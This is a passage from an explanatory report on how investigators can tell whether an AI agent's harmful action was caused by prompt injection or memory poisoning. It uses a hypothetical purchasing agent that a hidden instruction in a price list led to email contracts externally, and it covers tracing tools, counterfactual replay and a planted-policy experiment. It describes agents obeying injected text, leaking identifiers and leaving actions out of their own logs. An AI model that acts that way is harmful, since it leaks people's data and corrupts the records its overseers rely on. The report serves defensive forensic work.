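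OpenClaw also writes runtime logs, and a tool call that appears in them but not in the transcript can be evidence of tampering. OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours when it starts, so a team that restarts the agent before copying its disk could destroy evidence.

To find out why the agent acted, Gruber and Hilgert work backwards through the transcript from the action. They check whether the reasoning cites a user message, a memory entry, a scheduled trigger or the agent's own earlier reasoning. If the purchasing agent had kept such a transcript, the team would start at the call that sent the contracts, then go back through the calls that opened them to the result containing the price list. The hidden sentence would become a more likely cause if the agent began opening unrelated contracts only after reading the price list, but it could not have caused that step if the agent had already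 opened them.

The labels in a transcript can mislead an investigator about who made a request. OpenClaw can delegate part of a task to a subagent, whose transcript labels the main agent's instructions as coming from a "user". If the main agent passed on an injected request, an investigator could mistake it for a person's request unless they traced it back to the parent session.

OpenClaw does not save the assembled context, so investigators have to approximate it from the transcript and surrounding files, and they may miss a memory file that someone edited by hand. The recorded reasoning may also be incomplete. Some providers return summaries instead of the full text, and Gruber and Hilgert cite evidence that models' stated reasoning often omits the cues that shaped their answers. Reasoning that refers to the white sentence would be a strong lead, but the lack of such a reference would not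 rule out the price list as the source of the injection.

OpenClaw left different traces even when the request was identical: when asked to set a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of recurring tasks. The study covered one product on one operating system, so its file locations won't apply to the manufacturer's agent. Its broader categories of evidence probably still apply, since the published artefacts from two other AI systems also fitted them.

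### Where a hijacked action falls on the scale of origins

Gruber and Hilgert sort an agent's actions by origin into four grades: those the user explicitly requested, those the agent inferred from an unclear request, those the agent began by itself ("autonomously initiated"), and those whose origin cannot be determined from the evidence ("indeterminate"). A hijacked action does not fit well into any of these grades.

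The buyer did not tell the agent to email contracts outside the company, and the request to compare prices was not ambiguous enough to explain the emails. Labeling the action "autonomously initiated" would be the most damaging mistake, because it would group a hijacked agent with misaligned ones and omit the outsider's role. An investigator might choose that label because no user message asked for the emails. "Indeterminate" is safer, but it would understate what the team knew once it had linked the emails to the hidden sentence.

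The scale focuses on the user's part in the action, which is reasonable for a personal assistant whose owner may be a suspect. Insider investigations need a further grade, "externally instructed", for actions caused by text from someone with no authority over the agent. The team should use this grade only after testing whether such text caused the action. Until then, the team can record the action as indeterminate and note where the suspicious text appeared.

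### Why the agent's own record is insufficient

*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) argues that prompt injection is a problem of reconstruction as well as prevention. An organisation may later have to show which outside content an agent accessed, what instructions that content contained, which agent processed it, which policy checks ran and what actions followed. Brömme considers an agent's reports on itself "useful, but insufficient", because the agent whose conduct is in question may also be the one reporting it. A hijacked agent's reports are a worse problem, since the injected text might also instruct it to leave the action out.

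*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which an agent's log lists three emails and an independent gateway shows four. An auditor with only the agent's log could not tell whether the fourth email existed, so the only sound verdict would be "undecidable". The manufacturer's mail server is already close to such a gateway because it records messages whether or not the agent reports them. The team should check the agent's log and the mail server's records for emails that appear in one but not the other, although this comparison can reveal only missing emails, not gaps in the record of what the agent read.

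Brömme also suggests a measure of how much the record captured:

C = M / N

N is the number of events for which the organisation's rules require a record, and M is the number of those events that have at least one validated record. If the rules require a record of every email, and the mail server counted 20 emails but the agent's records match only 19, C is 19/20, or 0.95. N has to come from a source other than the agent's own records, because otherwise an email missing from those records would be left out of both N and M, and C would still be 1. Even a correctly measured C of 1 would not rule out events that nobody expected.

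Protecting records from alteration is a separate task. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, lets the team check that its copy has not changed since the hash was computed. It does not show that the original was accurate or complete, so hashing the logs now would not reveal edits made in the previous two weeks. Nian and colleagues rank stronger arrangements, from logs that only accept additions, through logs in which each entry is cryptographically tied to the one before, to signed logs that a third party can verify. In their tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so delay is a poor reason not to keep such a record.

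Brömme's paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so it does not show how well such a system would work after a real injection. But it offers a useful practice for the case file, which is to note beside each item what that item supports and what it leaves unproven.

### How access limits the conclusion

Once the team has secured the evidence, it needs a list of causes to test. Dehghantanha and Homayoun name poisoned training data, backdoors hidden in the model, prompt injection, poisoned document stores, jailbreaks, gradual changes in the model's behaviour, and supply-chain tampering, including replacing the model. They add a null hypothesis, "benign but harmful", in which a properly functioning model causes harm without any attack. This discourages investigators from looking for an attacker in every incident. A list for classifying insiders also needs to include a deployer's own bad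 instructions and a misaligned agent, which have no clear place in theirs.

An investigator's confidence in choosing between these causes depends on their access to the system. White-box investigators have the model's internals and training data. Grey-box investigators have the deployed system's prompts, logs, documents and tool records, but not the model. Black-box investigators see only inputs, outputs and other outward behaviour.

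Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the difference with an invented financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider, with white-box access, traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples and reports high confidence. The firm running the assistant, with grey-box access, finds that a suspect document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and reports medium confidence. A regulator with black-box access can demonstrate the harmful pattern but cannot isolate its cause, so its confidence is low.

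This ranking suits the example because the cause lay in the training data. In a suspected hijacking, the most important evidence is the context, which a grey-box deployer may have and a provider may not have kept. The manufacturer might be better able than the provider to show that the hidden sentence reached the model, but it would still need the provider's help to examine the model for a backdoor. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe the three levels as a rough shorthand and say that nobody has yet evaluated their workflow across real investigations.

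It therefore makes sense for the manufacturer to grade its confidence in each finding separately. The mail server and the agent's account already support high confidence that the agent sent the contracts. Confidence that it read the hidden sentence depends on whether the context survived, because the software that opened the price list may have dropped the white text before passing the rest to the model.

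## Testing whether the injected text caused the action

Even if the context survived and contains the hidden sentence, investigators need separate evidence for the third condition of the membership test, that the instruction caused the action. Agents often receive such instructions and ignore them.

### Presence, response and necessity

The team should distinguish three findings. Presence means the text was in the agent's context before the agent acted. Response means the text changed the agent's behaviour in some way. Necessity means the agent would not have taken the harmful action without the text, and the classification depends on this finding.

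An agent can respond to an injected instruction without obeying it, for example by warning the buyer that the price list contains a suspicious request. It can also take the instructed action when it would have done so anyway. For example, the old system-prompt line about the law firm might have made the purchasing agent send contracts out regardless of what the supplier's document contained.

Experiments show that injected text often has no effect. In *PromptLocate*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025) planted instructions in the tool results of agents running on GPT-4o, in simulated environments from the AgentDojo benchmark. On a scale from 0 to 1, attack success was 0.92 in a Slack environment and 0.23 in an office workspace. In another test, they split an injected instruction across three fake product reviews, and the model's summary repeated the planted complaint for 30 per cent of the products.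 Their tool for finding injected text missed 2 per cent of the fake reviews, so it found most of those that had not influenced the summary.

Detectors have the same limit. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes detection, which establishes whether a text contains an injected instruction, from attribution, which traces an output back to the text responsible. The paper's detector classifies a document using a language model's internal state after the model has read it. On average, it wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of clean samples and missed 1.4 per cent of contaminated ones. DataSentinel, an earlier detector, flagged every clean sample in two sets of long documents. A team that ran a detector like that on the contracts folder could find every contract flagged, whether or not it contained an injected instruction.

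Sometimes the action itself is good evidence that the agent responded to the injected text. If the address that received the contracts appears in the hidden sentence and nowhere else in the context, the agent almost certainly took it from there. The team would still not know whether the agent would have sent the same contracts to someone else without that sentence.

### Tracing an output back to passages in the context

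Context-tracing methods take something the model produced and rank the passages in its context by how much they contributed to it. In the purchasing case, the team would trace the agent's request to send the emails. The team should also trace the agent's earlier request to open the other contracts, since the injected sentence may have had its effect there.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches the context by repeated halving. The investigator supplies the instructions, the output, and the context cut into passages of about 100 words. TracLLM splits the passages in half, then splits each half again, until it has more groups than the number of passages it will return, normally five. A context of 200 passages gives eight groups of 25. TracLLM scores each group by how much it raises the probability of the output and keeps the five best. It then halves those groups and repeats the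 scoring and selection until only single passages remain.

The scoring must account for passages that work together. TracLLM adds the groups to the context in 20 random orders and records how much each addition raises the probability of the output, an approach based on the Shapley value from game theory. It averages only the largest fifth of the increases, because half an instruction may have no effect without the other half. It also repeats the search with two simpler scores, one measuring the effect of each group on its own and the other the effect of removing it, and gives each passage its best result.

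The main test used 100 documents from each of three collections: stories, meeting transcripts and sets of Wikipedia paragraphs. Average document length ranged from about 10,600 to 18,400 words across the collections. Wang and colleagues inserted an instruction to give a wrong answer at five random places in each document, then put a question to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Between 94 and 98 per cent of the passages TracLLM named contained injected text (its precision), and it found 77 to 84 per cent of the passages that did (its recall). Recall fell short partly because TracLLM could name only five passages, while the published figures imply that the five insertions touched about six on average. A trace took between 359 and 645 seconds on average.

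TracLLM has to run the model many times on altered contexts, and normally uses the probability the model assigns to the original output. If a provider does not disclose probabilities, TracLLM can instead compare the wording of each new output with the original.

Asking the model which passages it relied on would take much less computation. In the same tests, GPT-4o's own citations had a precision of 0.63 to 0.83 for injected instructions. When the malicious text also included a request not to cite it, precision fell to 0.44–0.57.

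*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of the repeated runs by using attention weights, numbers inside the model that govern how much each new token draws on each earlier one. It feeds the context and the finished output back into the model and averages the weights linking them. Attention tends to collect on a few tokens, such as full stops, so AttnTrace scores each passage by only its five most heavily weighted tokens. Attention also spreads out when several passages make the same output more likely, so AttnTrace repeats the calculation on 30 random selections, each containing 40 per cent of the passages, and averages the results.

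On the same documents and model as TracLLM, AttnTrace had a precision of 0.96 to 0.99 and a recall of 0.78 to 0.85, and took 19 to 44 seconds. Providers of closed models do not expose attention weights, so an investigator has to use an open model as a stand-in. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B standing in for GPT-5, removing the five passages that AttnTrace identified cut the attack's success rate from 60 per cent to zero. However, the attention weights describe how the stand-in processes the text, so they are weaker evidence about the model that took the action.

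One of the paper's case studies resembles the purchasing case. GPT-4o-mini reviewed an 18,350-word research paper containing a hidden instruction to write a positive review, and it strongly recommended acceptance. Human readers could not see the instruction in the PDF, but the software that converted the PDF to text kept it. AttnTrace ranked the passage containing the instruction highest, in 36 seconds. But the case study did not test the same paper without the instruction, so the model might have recommended acceptance anyway.

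PromptLocate finds injected text without using the agent's output. It cuts a document into segments wherever neighbouring words differ sharply in meaning, as measured by their embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model). A binary search then finds the earliest segment at which a detector, run on the text from the start of the document, flags an injection. PromptLocate sets that segment aside and repeats the search until the detector no longer flags the rest. Attackers often supply data along with an instruction, and the detector tends to miss it, so a last step looks just after each instruction for text that lowers the probability a small language model assigns to the remainder of the document.

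Jia and colleagues report that the method has a precision of 0.86 to 0.98 and a recall of 0.73 to 0.96 on AgentDojo's tool results, and takes about 11 seconds per sample. It may do much worse on long contexts. When AttnTrace tested it on one collection of long documents, it flagged an average of 1,173 tokens, of which about 1,093 were clean. AttnTrace proposes a competing method, but its explanation that the detector had not been trained on long documents is plausible.

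| Method | What its ranking or flag reflects | Precision | Recall | Seconds | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | Change in the output's probability as passages come and go | 0.94–0.98 | 0.77–0.84 | 359–645 | Many runs of the model, ideally with probabilities |
| AttnTrace | Attention between passages and output | 0.96–0.99 | 0.78–0.85 | 19–44 | Attention weights, or an open stand-in |
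| PromptLocate | Resemblance to an injected prompt | 0.86–0.98 | 0.73–0.96 | About 11 | The suspect text and small open models |

The first two rows can be compared with each other but not with the third, which counts words instead of passages and comes from a different benchmark. Of the three methods' original evaluations, only PromptLocate's included instructions planted in tool results. The agent tests of TracLLM and AttnTrace used poisoned memories.

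PromptLocate provides evidence that the injected text was present, while TracLLM and AttnTrace provide evidence that the model responded to it. TracLLM comes closer to showing that the text was necessary for the action, because it changes the context and measures the effect. However, TracLLM and AttnTrace both return a fixed number of passages, even if none of them had much influence on the output. A high rank for the hidden sentence makes it the leading candidate, but the team still has to test whether it caused the action.

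### Assigning blame from a recorded trace

Some tools try to identify the cause of a failure from the agent's trace, including Counterfactual Composition Testing, the Who&When methods and *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026). AgentAudit works on a finished trace without running the agent again. Ten modules score stages such as planning, memory and tool choice, partly by using a language model as a judge. Another module then assigns a primary cause to any failure, such as prompt injection or memory poisoning.

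The evidence for these verdicts is thin. The study ran five models once each on nine tasks, 45 runs in all. Claude Sonnet 5 judged every run, including its own, and ranked first. Nag and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. The results list the causes AgentAudit assigned but not how often they were correct.

Two of the tasks allow a rough check on AgentAudit. In one, an email contained an injected instruction. Across the four models with published verdicts, AgentAudit attributed the failure to a departure from the expected sequence of steps twice, to the planner once and to a tool's output once, but never to the injection. Some of those agents may have failed for unrelated reasons, but AgentAudit classed Claude Sonnet 5 as having understood the malicious instruction and carried it out. The other task, planning a trip, was a harmless control with no malicious instruction, yet AgentAudit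 put GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in that same class.

AgentAudit also compares each trace with a correct answer and an expected sequence of tool calls. A benchmark designer can supply these in advance, but the manufacturer's team would have to reconstruct them after the incident. For now, such a verdict is at most a suggestion of where to look.

### Counterfactual replay

Counterfactual replay directly tests whether the suspect text was necessary for the harmful action. The investigator reruns the agent many times, with and without the text, and compares how often it takes the action. A good replay has three arms: the original text, the text removed, and harmless text of equal length in its place, such as a line about delivery times that contains no instruction. The third arm is needed because deleting text also shortens the context and shifts everything after it. Wang and colleagues suspect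 that changes in length are one reason removal-based tracing methods make mistakes.

A replay depends on what the team preserved, especially the context, the model version and the tool results. In the purchasing case, the replay should begin just before the agent opened the price list. If it began just before the emails, the context would already include the agent's requests to open eleven contracts. Through those requests, the injected sentence could still influence the agent even in runs where the team had deleted it. The runs also need a dummy mailbox so that the contracts don't leak again.

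Before starting, the team should decide what counts as the harmful action. It can test whether the injected sentence caused a leak by counting every email that sends contracts outside the company. If it counted only emails to the address in the sentence, removing the sentence would almost guarantee a count of zero, even if the agent still sent contracts to another outside address.

Suppose the team runs each arm 50 times and gets these invented results:

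| Arm | Runs with a leak | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original price list | 36 of 50 | 0.72 | 0.58 to 0.83 |
| Hidden sentence removed | 1 of 50 | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.10 |
| Harmless sentence of equal length | 2 of 50 | 0.04 | 0.01 to 0.13 |

The intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small samples. The harmless sentence produced almost the same result as deletion, so the change in length does not explain the difference. If the harmless sentence had produced 20 leaks, the team would have to find out what else about the edited document was affecting the agent.

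The useful summary is the excess share, the proportion of leaks with the text present that exceeds what the agent would produce without it:

excess share = (rate with text − rate without text) / rate with text

Here it is (0.72 − 0.02) / 0.72 = 0.97. Using the harmless sentence as the comparison gives 0.94.

Now suppose the agent leaks contracts in 30 of 50 runs without the sentence. The original arm still has 36 leaks, so a team that ran only that arm could not tell the two cases apart. The excess share is now (0.72 − 0.60) / 0.72 = 0.17. Something else is causing most of the leaks, so the team should examine the system prompt and the agent's memory.

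The baseline can be high in practice. In one TracLLM experiment, Wang and colleagues planted three false texts for each question in the document collection that Llama 3.1 8B consulted. On one set of questions, the model gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer 68 per cent of the time with the attack and 17 per cent of the time without it, so the excess share is 0.75. The baseline was zero for the injected instructions in long documents.

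With 50 runs per arm, the excess share is uncertain. For 36 leaks against 1, a common approximation based on the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.81 to just under 1. The approximation is rough when one count is so small, but even the low end leaves little doubt that the sentence mattered. For 36 against 30, the interval runs from −0.11 to 0.37, which includes zero, so the sentence may have had no effect. The team would need about 240 runs per arm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between leak rates of 0.72 and 0.60.

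### When the excess share is a probability of necessity

The excess share describes a set of runs, but the team wants to know about one past incident. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined a quantity that connects the two, called the probability of necessity. It is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the suspected cause, given that both occurred. It resembles the "but for" test that courts use to decide whether one event caused another.

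The excess share equals the probability of necessity if two conditions hold. First, the text must be the only relevant difference between the arms, which a careful replay ensures because the investigator controls what changes. Second, the text must never prevent a leak that would otherwise have happened. This second condition, called monotonicity, could fail here because a clumsy injected instruction might lead a model to treat it as a possible attack and withhold contracts that it would otherwise have sent because of an old system prompt.

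Without monotonicity, the excess share is only a lower limit on the probability of necessity. The upper limit is the rate at which the agent does not leak without the injected text, divided by the rate at which it leaks with the text, or 1 if that is smaller. For 36 leaks against 1, the probability lies between 0.97 and 1, so monotonicity hardly matters. For 36 against 30, it lies between 0.17 and 0.40 / 0.72 = 0.56. To reach 0.56, the text would have to prevent leaks in 28 per cent of runs while causing them in 40 per cent. This seems unlikely, though the leak counts alone do not rule it out. These limits treat the measured rates as exact, so they do not include sampling error.

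The result applies to the incident only if the replay reproduces the incident's conditions. For the membership test, a reasonable rule would be to accept causation when the low end of the interval for the excess share is above one half, since it is then more likely than not that the leak depended on the injected text. The hypothetical result of 36 against 1 easily meets this rule.

### What can defeat a replay

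The original arm can be misleading if the model has changed. The AttnTrace experiments tried the same kind of injected instruction on twelve models, most now out of date, and it succeeded between 38 and 86 per cent of the time. Newer versions were not always more resistant. The success rate fell from 82 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 63 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini, but rose from 38 per cent for Claude Haiku 3 to 59 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5. If the manufacturer's provider has replaced the model since the leak, 50 runs without a leak would not rule out the price list as the cause, because the new model may resist an instruction that the old one followed.

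Live tools may also return different results in the rerun, because the supplier may have corrected the price list or a web page may have changed or vanished. Playing back the recorded results solves this only while the agent makes the same calls as before. Once the team removes the injected sentence, the agent may open a file it didn't open during the incident, which has no recorded result. The team then needs a working copy of the contracts folder as it stood at the time of the leak.

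A single replay proves very little because the agent's output is partly random. An agent that leaks in 72 per cent of runs will behave properly in the other 28 per cent, so one clean run with the original text is weak evidence that the text was harmless. Investigators can make the output more repeatable by having the model always choose the most probable next token, as the TracLLM experiments did. But this tests a different configuration if the deployed agent didn't work that way, and investigators can't estimate how often the agent leaks from one repeatable answer.

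Rare leaks are even harder to attribute. If the agent leaked in 2 of 50 runs with the sentence and none without it, the excess share would be 1, but chance could easily explain the difference. The sentence might still be the cause, because an attacker who sends the same document to hundreds of companies can profit from an instruction that seldom works. The team would need many more runs to tell whether the sentence made leaks more likely.

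When several injected texts are each enough to cause the action, testing them one at a time can miss their effect. Suppose the price list and an older note in the agent's memory both contain a request for the contracts. The agent leaks them in 36 of 50 runs with both texts present, 34 without the price list, 35 without the note, and 1 with neither. Testing the texts one at a time gives excess shares of 0.06 and 0.03, so neither seems to have caused the leak. Testing them together gives 0.97. Tracing by removal fails in the same way. Wang and colleagues inserted the instruction five times, and when they scored each passage only by the effect of deleting it, precision was just 0.17 to 0.21.

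The remedy is to remove all the suspect texts at once and then restore them one by one. TracLLM does something similar when a context contains more injected texts than it can identify in one search. It removes the passages it has found and searches again until the output changes. This took an average of 2.11 rounds when the researchers inserted ten instructions.

In the opposite case, an instruction works only when two texts are both present. Removing either one stops the leak, so each could have an excess share close to 1. The shares would then add up to nearly 2, so they can't be treated as portions of the blame.

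Instructions spread over several sessions are the hardest to replay. Wang and colleagues tested AttnTrace on instructions split into four fragments, placed at random in one long context. When the tool returned five passages, it found 77 to 87 per cent of the injected ones, and returning ten raised this to between 88 and 98 per cent. Every fragment was in the context the tool examined, but with a poisoned memory, the context at the time of the leak may hold only the agent's note and not the document it was based on.

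Deleting the note from the final session would show whether the leak depended on it, but not where the note came from. To test whether the suspect document produced the note, the team would have to restore the agent's memory to its state before the earlier session, remove the document, and rerun every session through the leak. Each additional session adds random variation and tool calls that may not have been recorded. If the team cannot reconstruct those sessions, it can still report that the note caused the leak and list the note's origin as unproven.

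## An experiment in which a planted document was blamed on the model

Replaying several sessions takes time and needs records that many teams won't have, so investigators may try to find the cause from the logs alone. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, cites an experiment in which attribution tools used only the logs of agents with a poisoned memory and mistook the poisoning for a misaligned model. The experiment, from May 2026, is the most direct test so far of whether investigators can tell the two apart, but its results don't fully support its headline claim that such tools consistently blame the model.

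### Three agents and a false policy

The researchers built a reporting system from three agents that shared one document store. One agent retrieved company policies, another summarised what they required, and the third wrote the final report. After each session, the software saved the agents' outputs in the store, where the agents could retrieve them in the next session. The store also held 90 genuine documents.

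The researchers then added a false policy that led the agents to put customer numbers, account numbers or patient identifiers into reports that were not supposed to contain them. They wrote or generated 70 such policies, 50 for finance and 20 for health care, and tested them on five open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. For each policy, they compared runs with and without it, much as in a counterfactual replay.

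Their main measure was the rate of prohibited identifiers with the policy minus the rate without it, which is the numerator of the excess share. The average difference was 0.69 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 0.51 for Mistral 7B, with the other three models in between. These averages cover 65 of the 70 policies. The researchers excluded the other five because gpt-oss-20b included the identifiers just as often without the policy. Counting those five as zeros would lower gpt-oss-20b's average to 0.64.

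The amount of harm measured depends on the counting method. A plain text search found the prohibited identifiers in about 19 per cent of outputs, while another language model, used as a judge, found them in 88 per cent. The researchers explain that many outputs conveyed the identifier without naming it. That may be true, but it means most of the measured harm depends on the judge model's interpretation.

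The effect also lasted. When the 14 strongest policies were tested on four of the models, the share of safe outputs fell to 19 per cent of its starting value by the fifth session and was at the same level after 20 sessions. In comparison runs without a false policy, the share rose slightly. Because the agents' own reports went back into the store, an investigator who arrived after several sessions might find the false rule in many documents besides the original.

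Safety classifiers would not have reliably alerted that investigator. The researchers ran four, and two, including one trained to detect memory poisoning, flagged nothing in 508 checks. The other two caught a minority of cases, mostly late. LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20 per cent at the final-report stage, and WildGuard flagged 14 per cent at upload and 30 per cent at the final-report stage. The written reasoning was more revealing, because gpt-oss-20b cited the false policy as its authority before complying for 59 of the 65 policies. Anyone who had kept that reasoning could have found the document and asked the compliance department whether it had issued the policy.

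### What the attribution methods concluded

The researchers next tested whether existing methods could identify the cause of harm in 64 cases where a planted policy had caused it. The methods came from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Who&When, a set of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, labelled with the agent and step that caused each failure.

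All three methods use a language model to read a log and name the agent and step at fault. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log at once. In the step-by-step method, it reads one entry at a time until it finds an error, and in binary search, it repeatedly chooses the half that contains the error. The experiment's new labels for these methods overstate what they do. Binary search is labelled "log-counterfactual", but it removes nothing from the context and reruns nothing. The step-by-step method is labelled "chain-of-thought attention", but unlike AttnTrace, it does not measure attention weights.

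| Who&When method | Label in the experiment | Memory | Model | Ambiguous | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | Log-correlation | 32 | 32 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Binary search | Log-counterfactual | 0 | 64 | 0 | 0.000 |
| Step-by-step | Chain-of-thought attention | 0 | 0 | 64 | 0.000 |

Only binary search attributed every case to the model. The step-by-step method returned "memory_ambiguous" 64 times, which the researchers scored as wrong because they assumed an organisation receiving this answer would retrain the model by default. They did not test that assumption, and a careful team might well respond by inspecting the memory. Across the three methods, 96 of the 192 verdicts blamed the model.

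The researchers also compare the 0.500 with a baseline of 0.535 and conclude that these failures are harder to attribute than ordinary ones. But the baseline is the accuracy that Zhang and colleagues reported for picking the responsible agent out of a group, which is a different task from choosing between memory and model, so the two figures aren't comparable. Even if they were, the gap would be only about two cases in 64.

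The experiment's most impressive statistic, a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻²², is calculated from the same baseline. It is 0.465 to the 64th power, the chance that a method with 53.5 per cent accuracy would be wrong in 64 independent cases. But the errors were probably not independent. A single bias toward the same wrong answer on every log of this kind would also make a method miss all 64.

A more serious problem is that the 64 cases included no truly misaligned agent. Without such cases, nobody can tell whether binary search weighed the evidence badly or would have answered "model" whatever it read. A method that always answered "memory" would have scored 100 per cent and been no use to an investigator. The next test should include both poisoned memories and misaligned models, and report how often each method mistakes one for the other.

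Bad results are also unsurprising because Zhang and colleagues designed their methods to find the agent at fault, and a document is not an agent. The all-at-once prompt requires the judge to name an agent. The experimenters must have changed the question, since the recorded answers include "memory", but they were still using the methods for something they weren't designed to do. Before relying on any such tool, the manufacturer's team should check that its possible answers include "an outsider's text in the agent's memory".

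### How far the indistinguishability theorem reaches

The researchers offer a theorem to explain why the methods failed. They compare two systems. In one, a sound model reads a planted policy. In the other, the memory is clean, but training has caused the model to include the prohibited identifiers at the same rate. The logs record the documents each agent retrieved, its outputs and the classifiers' verdicts. In the proof, the researchers replace the planted policy with harmless filler that the store would retrieve in the same position. They then argue that the two systems produce logs with the same distribution, so no audit of the model could distinguish them.

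Suppose the logs really are the same. It follows that a misaligned agent could have produced the log in front of the investigator. It does not follow that a misaligned agent is as likely an explanation as a planted document. In the odds form of Bayes' rule:

odds after reading the log = odds before × (probability of the log if the memory was poisoned / probability of the log if the model was misaligned)

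When the two probabilities are equal, the fraction is 1 and the log leaves the odds unchanged. A team that had good reason to think poisoning four times as likely as misalignment should still think so after reading the log. The theorem therefore supports binary search's answer of "model" in every case no more than it would have supported "memory".

The assumption that the logs are the same is also doubtful. The proof treats the planted policy and the filler as interchangeable because it assumes that every classifier passes both. But the theorem's logs contain the retrieved documents, and the policy, unlike the filler, directs agents to include account numbers. A person reading the documents would notice this difference, even if they could not yet tell whether the policy was genuine. The theorem fits much better where a log keeps only the identifiers of the files an agent opened, as Microsoft's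 Copilot audit records do. It does not cover examining the memory itself, including who uploaded each document and when, which the researchers recommend.

But they claim too much when they apply the result to adversarial testing of the model and analysis of its internal activations. Both can involve running the model on new inputs, which provides evidence beyond the old logs.

### Testing the model with clean memory

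The obvious new input is the same task without the suspect memory. In the purchasing case, the team would restore the agent's memory to a date before any suspect note arrived, then ask it again to compare the supplier's prices, using the dummy mailbox. The misaligned model in the theorem misbehaves even with a clean memory, so it would keep leaking, while a hijacked agent would usually stop. If the misaligned model leaked in 70 per cent of runs, the chance of ten runs without a leak would be 0.3¹⁰, or less than 1 in 100,000.

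The experiment included baseline runs of the same models without the planted policy, and the prohibited identifiers appeared much less often in those runs. The researchers therefore had evidence against blaming the model before they applied any attribution method. The theorem holds for an investigator who may only read the logs, but one with grey-box access is rarely limited to them.

A team can also keep the suspect memory and change the model. Each of the five models in the experiment included more prohibited identifiers, on average, when the false policy was present. Five developers are unlikely to have trained the same hidden aim into their models by accident, so a result like this makes the document a much better explanation than a hidden aim. This test gives weaker evidence than the clean-memory test, because the replacement model may be more or less likely to follow the document than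 the deployed one.

Some results would be harder to interpret. For the five excluded policies, gpt-oss-20b included the identifiers whether or not it had read the false policy. A clean-memory test would correctly rule out the document as the cause, but it would not establish misalignment, since the model may just have been writing wordy reports. A model might also misbehave only in circumstances that the clean memory doesn't reproduce. Chen and colleagues point out that unsafe material can lie dormant until a later task activates it, so a run without misbehavior does not prove that a system is safe. The memory must also actually be clean. If earlier reports repeated the false rule and the team deleted only the original document, the agents could keep breaking the real policy, making the model appear to be at fault.

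A clean-memory test can establish that something in the memory caused the leak without identifying the document. *SEABench* (2026) has a similar limitation. It compares agents that modify themselves as they work with agents that do not. It attributes safety failures to self-modification as a whole and leaves the question of which change was responsible to later research.

### Finding the planted document

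The experiment's method for this last step, Counterfactual Composition Testing, removes documents one at a time. It first runs the system three times to confirm that the harm recurs in at least two runs. It then removes the document that the agents retrieve most often and runs the system three more times. If the harm appears in at most one of those runs, the method identifies that document as the cause. Otherwise, it puts the document back and tries the next one.

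It found the planted policy in 21 of 25 attacks. The researchers excluded one attack in which the harm did not recur, so the published detection rate is 87.5 per cent (21 of 24). With so few cases, the 95 per cent Wilson interval is wide, from 69 to 96 per cent. RAGForensics, an existing tool that judges documents by their content, did not find the planted policy in any attack. The figures are also slightly inflated, because the researchers ran the evaluation six times, made adjustments between runs, and reported the last. Two of the earlier runs each produced a false alarm.

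The final run produced no false alarms in its 14 harmless scenarios, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 22 per cent. The method names no cause when it can't reproduce any harm, so a harmless scenario in which the agents behaved well would pass automatically. A harder test would pair innocent documents with a model that leaked data without any document causing it. Three of the missed attacks come close to this, because gpt-oss-20b kept producing patient identifiers after the planted policy was removed. In those cases, the method correctly did not blame any other document.

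Three runs per document may be too few outside the laboratory. Suppose an agent leaks in 72 per cent of runs, as in the invented replay of the purchasing case. Removing a harmless document would not change that rate, but in about 19 per cent of three-run tests the agent would leak in fewer than two of the three runs, and the method would identify the wrong document. If it tested two harmless documents before the one that caused the leak, the chance of a wrong answer would be about 35 per cent. The team could use the method to draw up a shortlist and then test each candidate with a full replay.

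Like other tests that remove one item at a time, the method can also miss a cause that several documents share, which is likely once an agent has copied a false rule into its own reports. By then, deleting the source may not help. Chen and colleagues cite SkillJack, an attack in which an agent turns poisoned records into a reusable skill. The attack still worked in 80 per cent of cases after the original records were deleted.

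### Monitoring retrieval and labelling sources

The experiment's other two remedies work before anyone has reported harm. Retrieval monitoring looks for documents that the store returns for very different questions. In the test, it perfectly separated the planted policies from the eight genuine documents. The planted policies reached all three agents, whose questions differed, while each genuine document came up for at most one type of question.

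That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the researchers set the threshold just below the lowest score among the planted policies, using the same documents on which they measured success. Many companies also have a general confidentiality policy that ought to come up whatever an agent asks, and the monitor might flag it. There is also an error somewhere in the scoring. The published formula averages the cosine distance between the agents' questions, which cannot exceed 1.5 for three questions, but the reported score for finance is 1.544. A different scaling would probably explain this and would not affect the separation, but anyone rebuilding the monitor would have to work out which version the researchers used.

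Provenance labels are simpler. When someone uploads a document from outside, the software labels it as external. Whenever an agent later retrieves the document, the software removes wording that directs agents to include particular data. The label is stored with the document, so it lasts from one session to the next. FIDES, an earlier system that keeps labels only during a session, had lost them by the second session in 101 of 110 trials, and the attack succeeded in all 101.

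Permanent labels blocked 107 of the 110 attacks, the published 97.3 per cent. In a separate set of 55 trials, they blocked all 24 attacks in finance and 13 of 15 in health care with Llama and OLMo, but only 1 of 16 in health care with gpt-oss-20b and Mistral. The label was still attached in every trial. According to the researchers, those last two models inferred from the medical vocabulary in earlier reports that identifiers belonged there, even after the software had removed the instruction. The researchers advise against combining groups that behave so differently. Given that variation, a manufacturer shouldn't expect the 97.3 per cent to carry over to its own documents.

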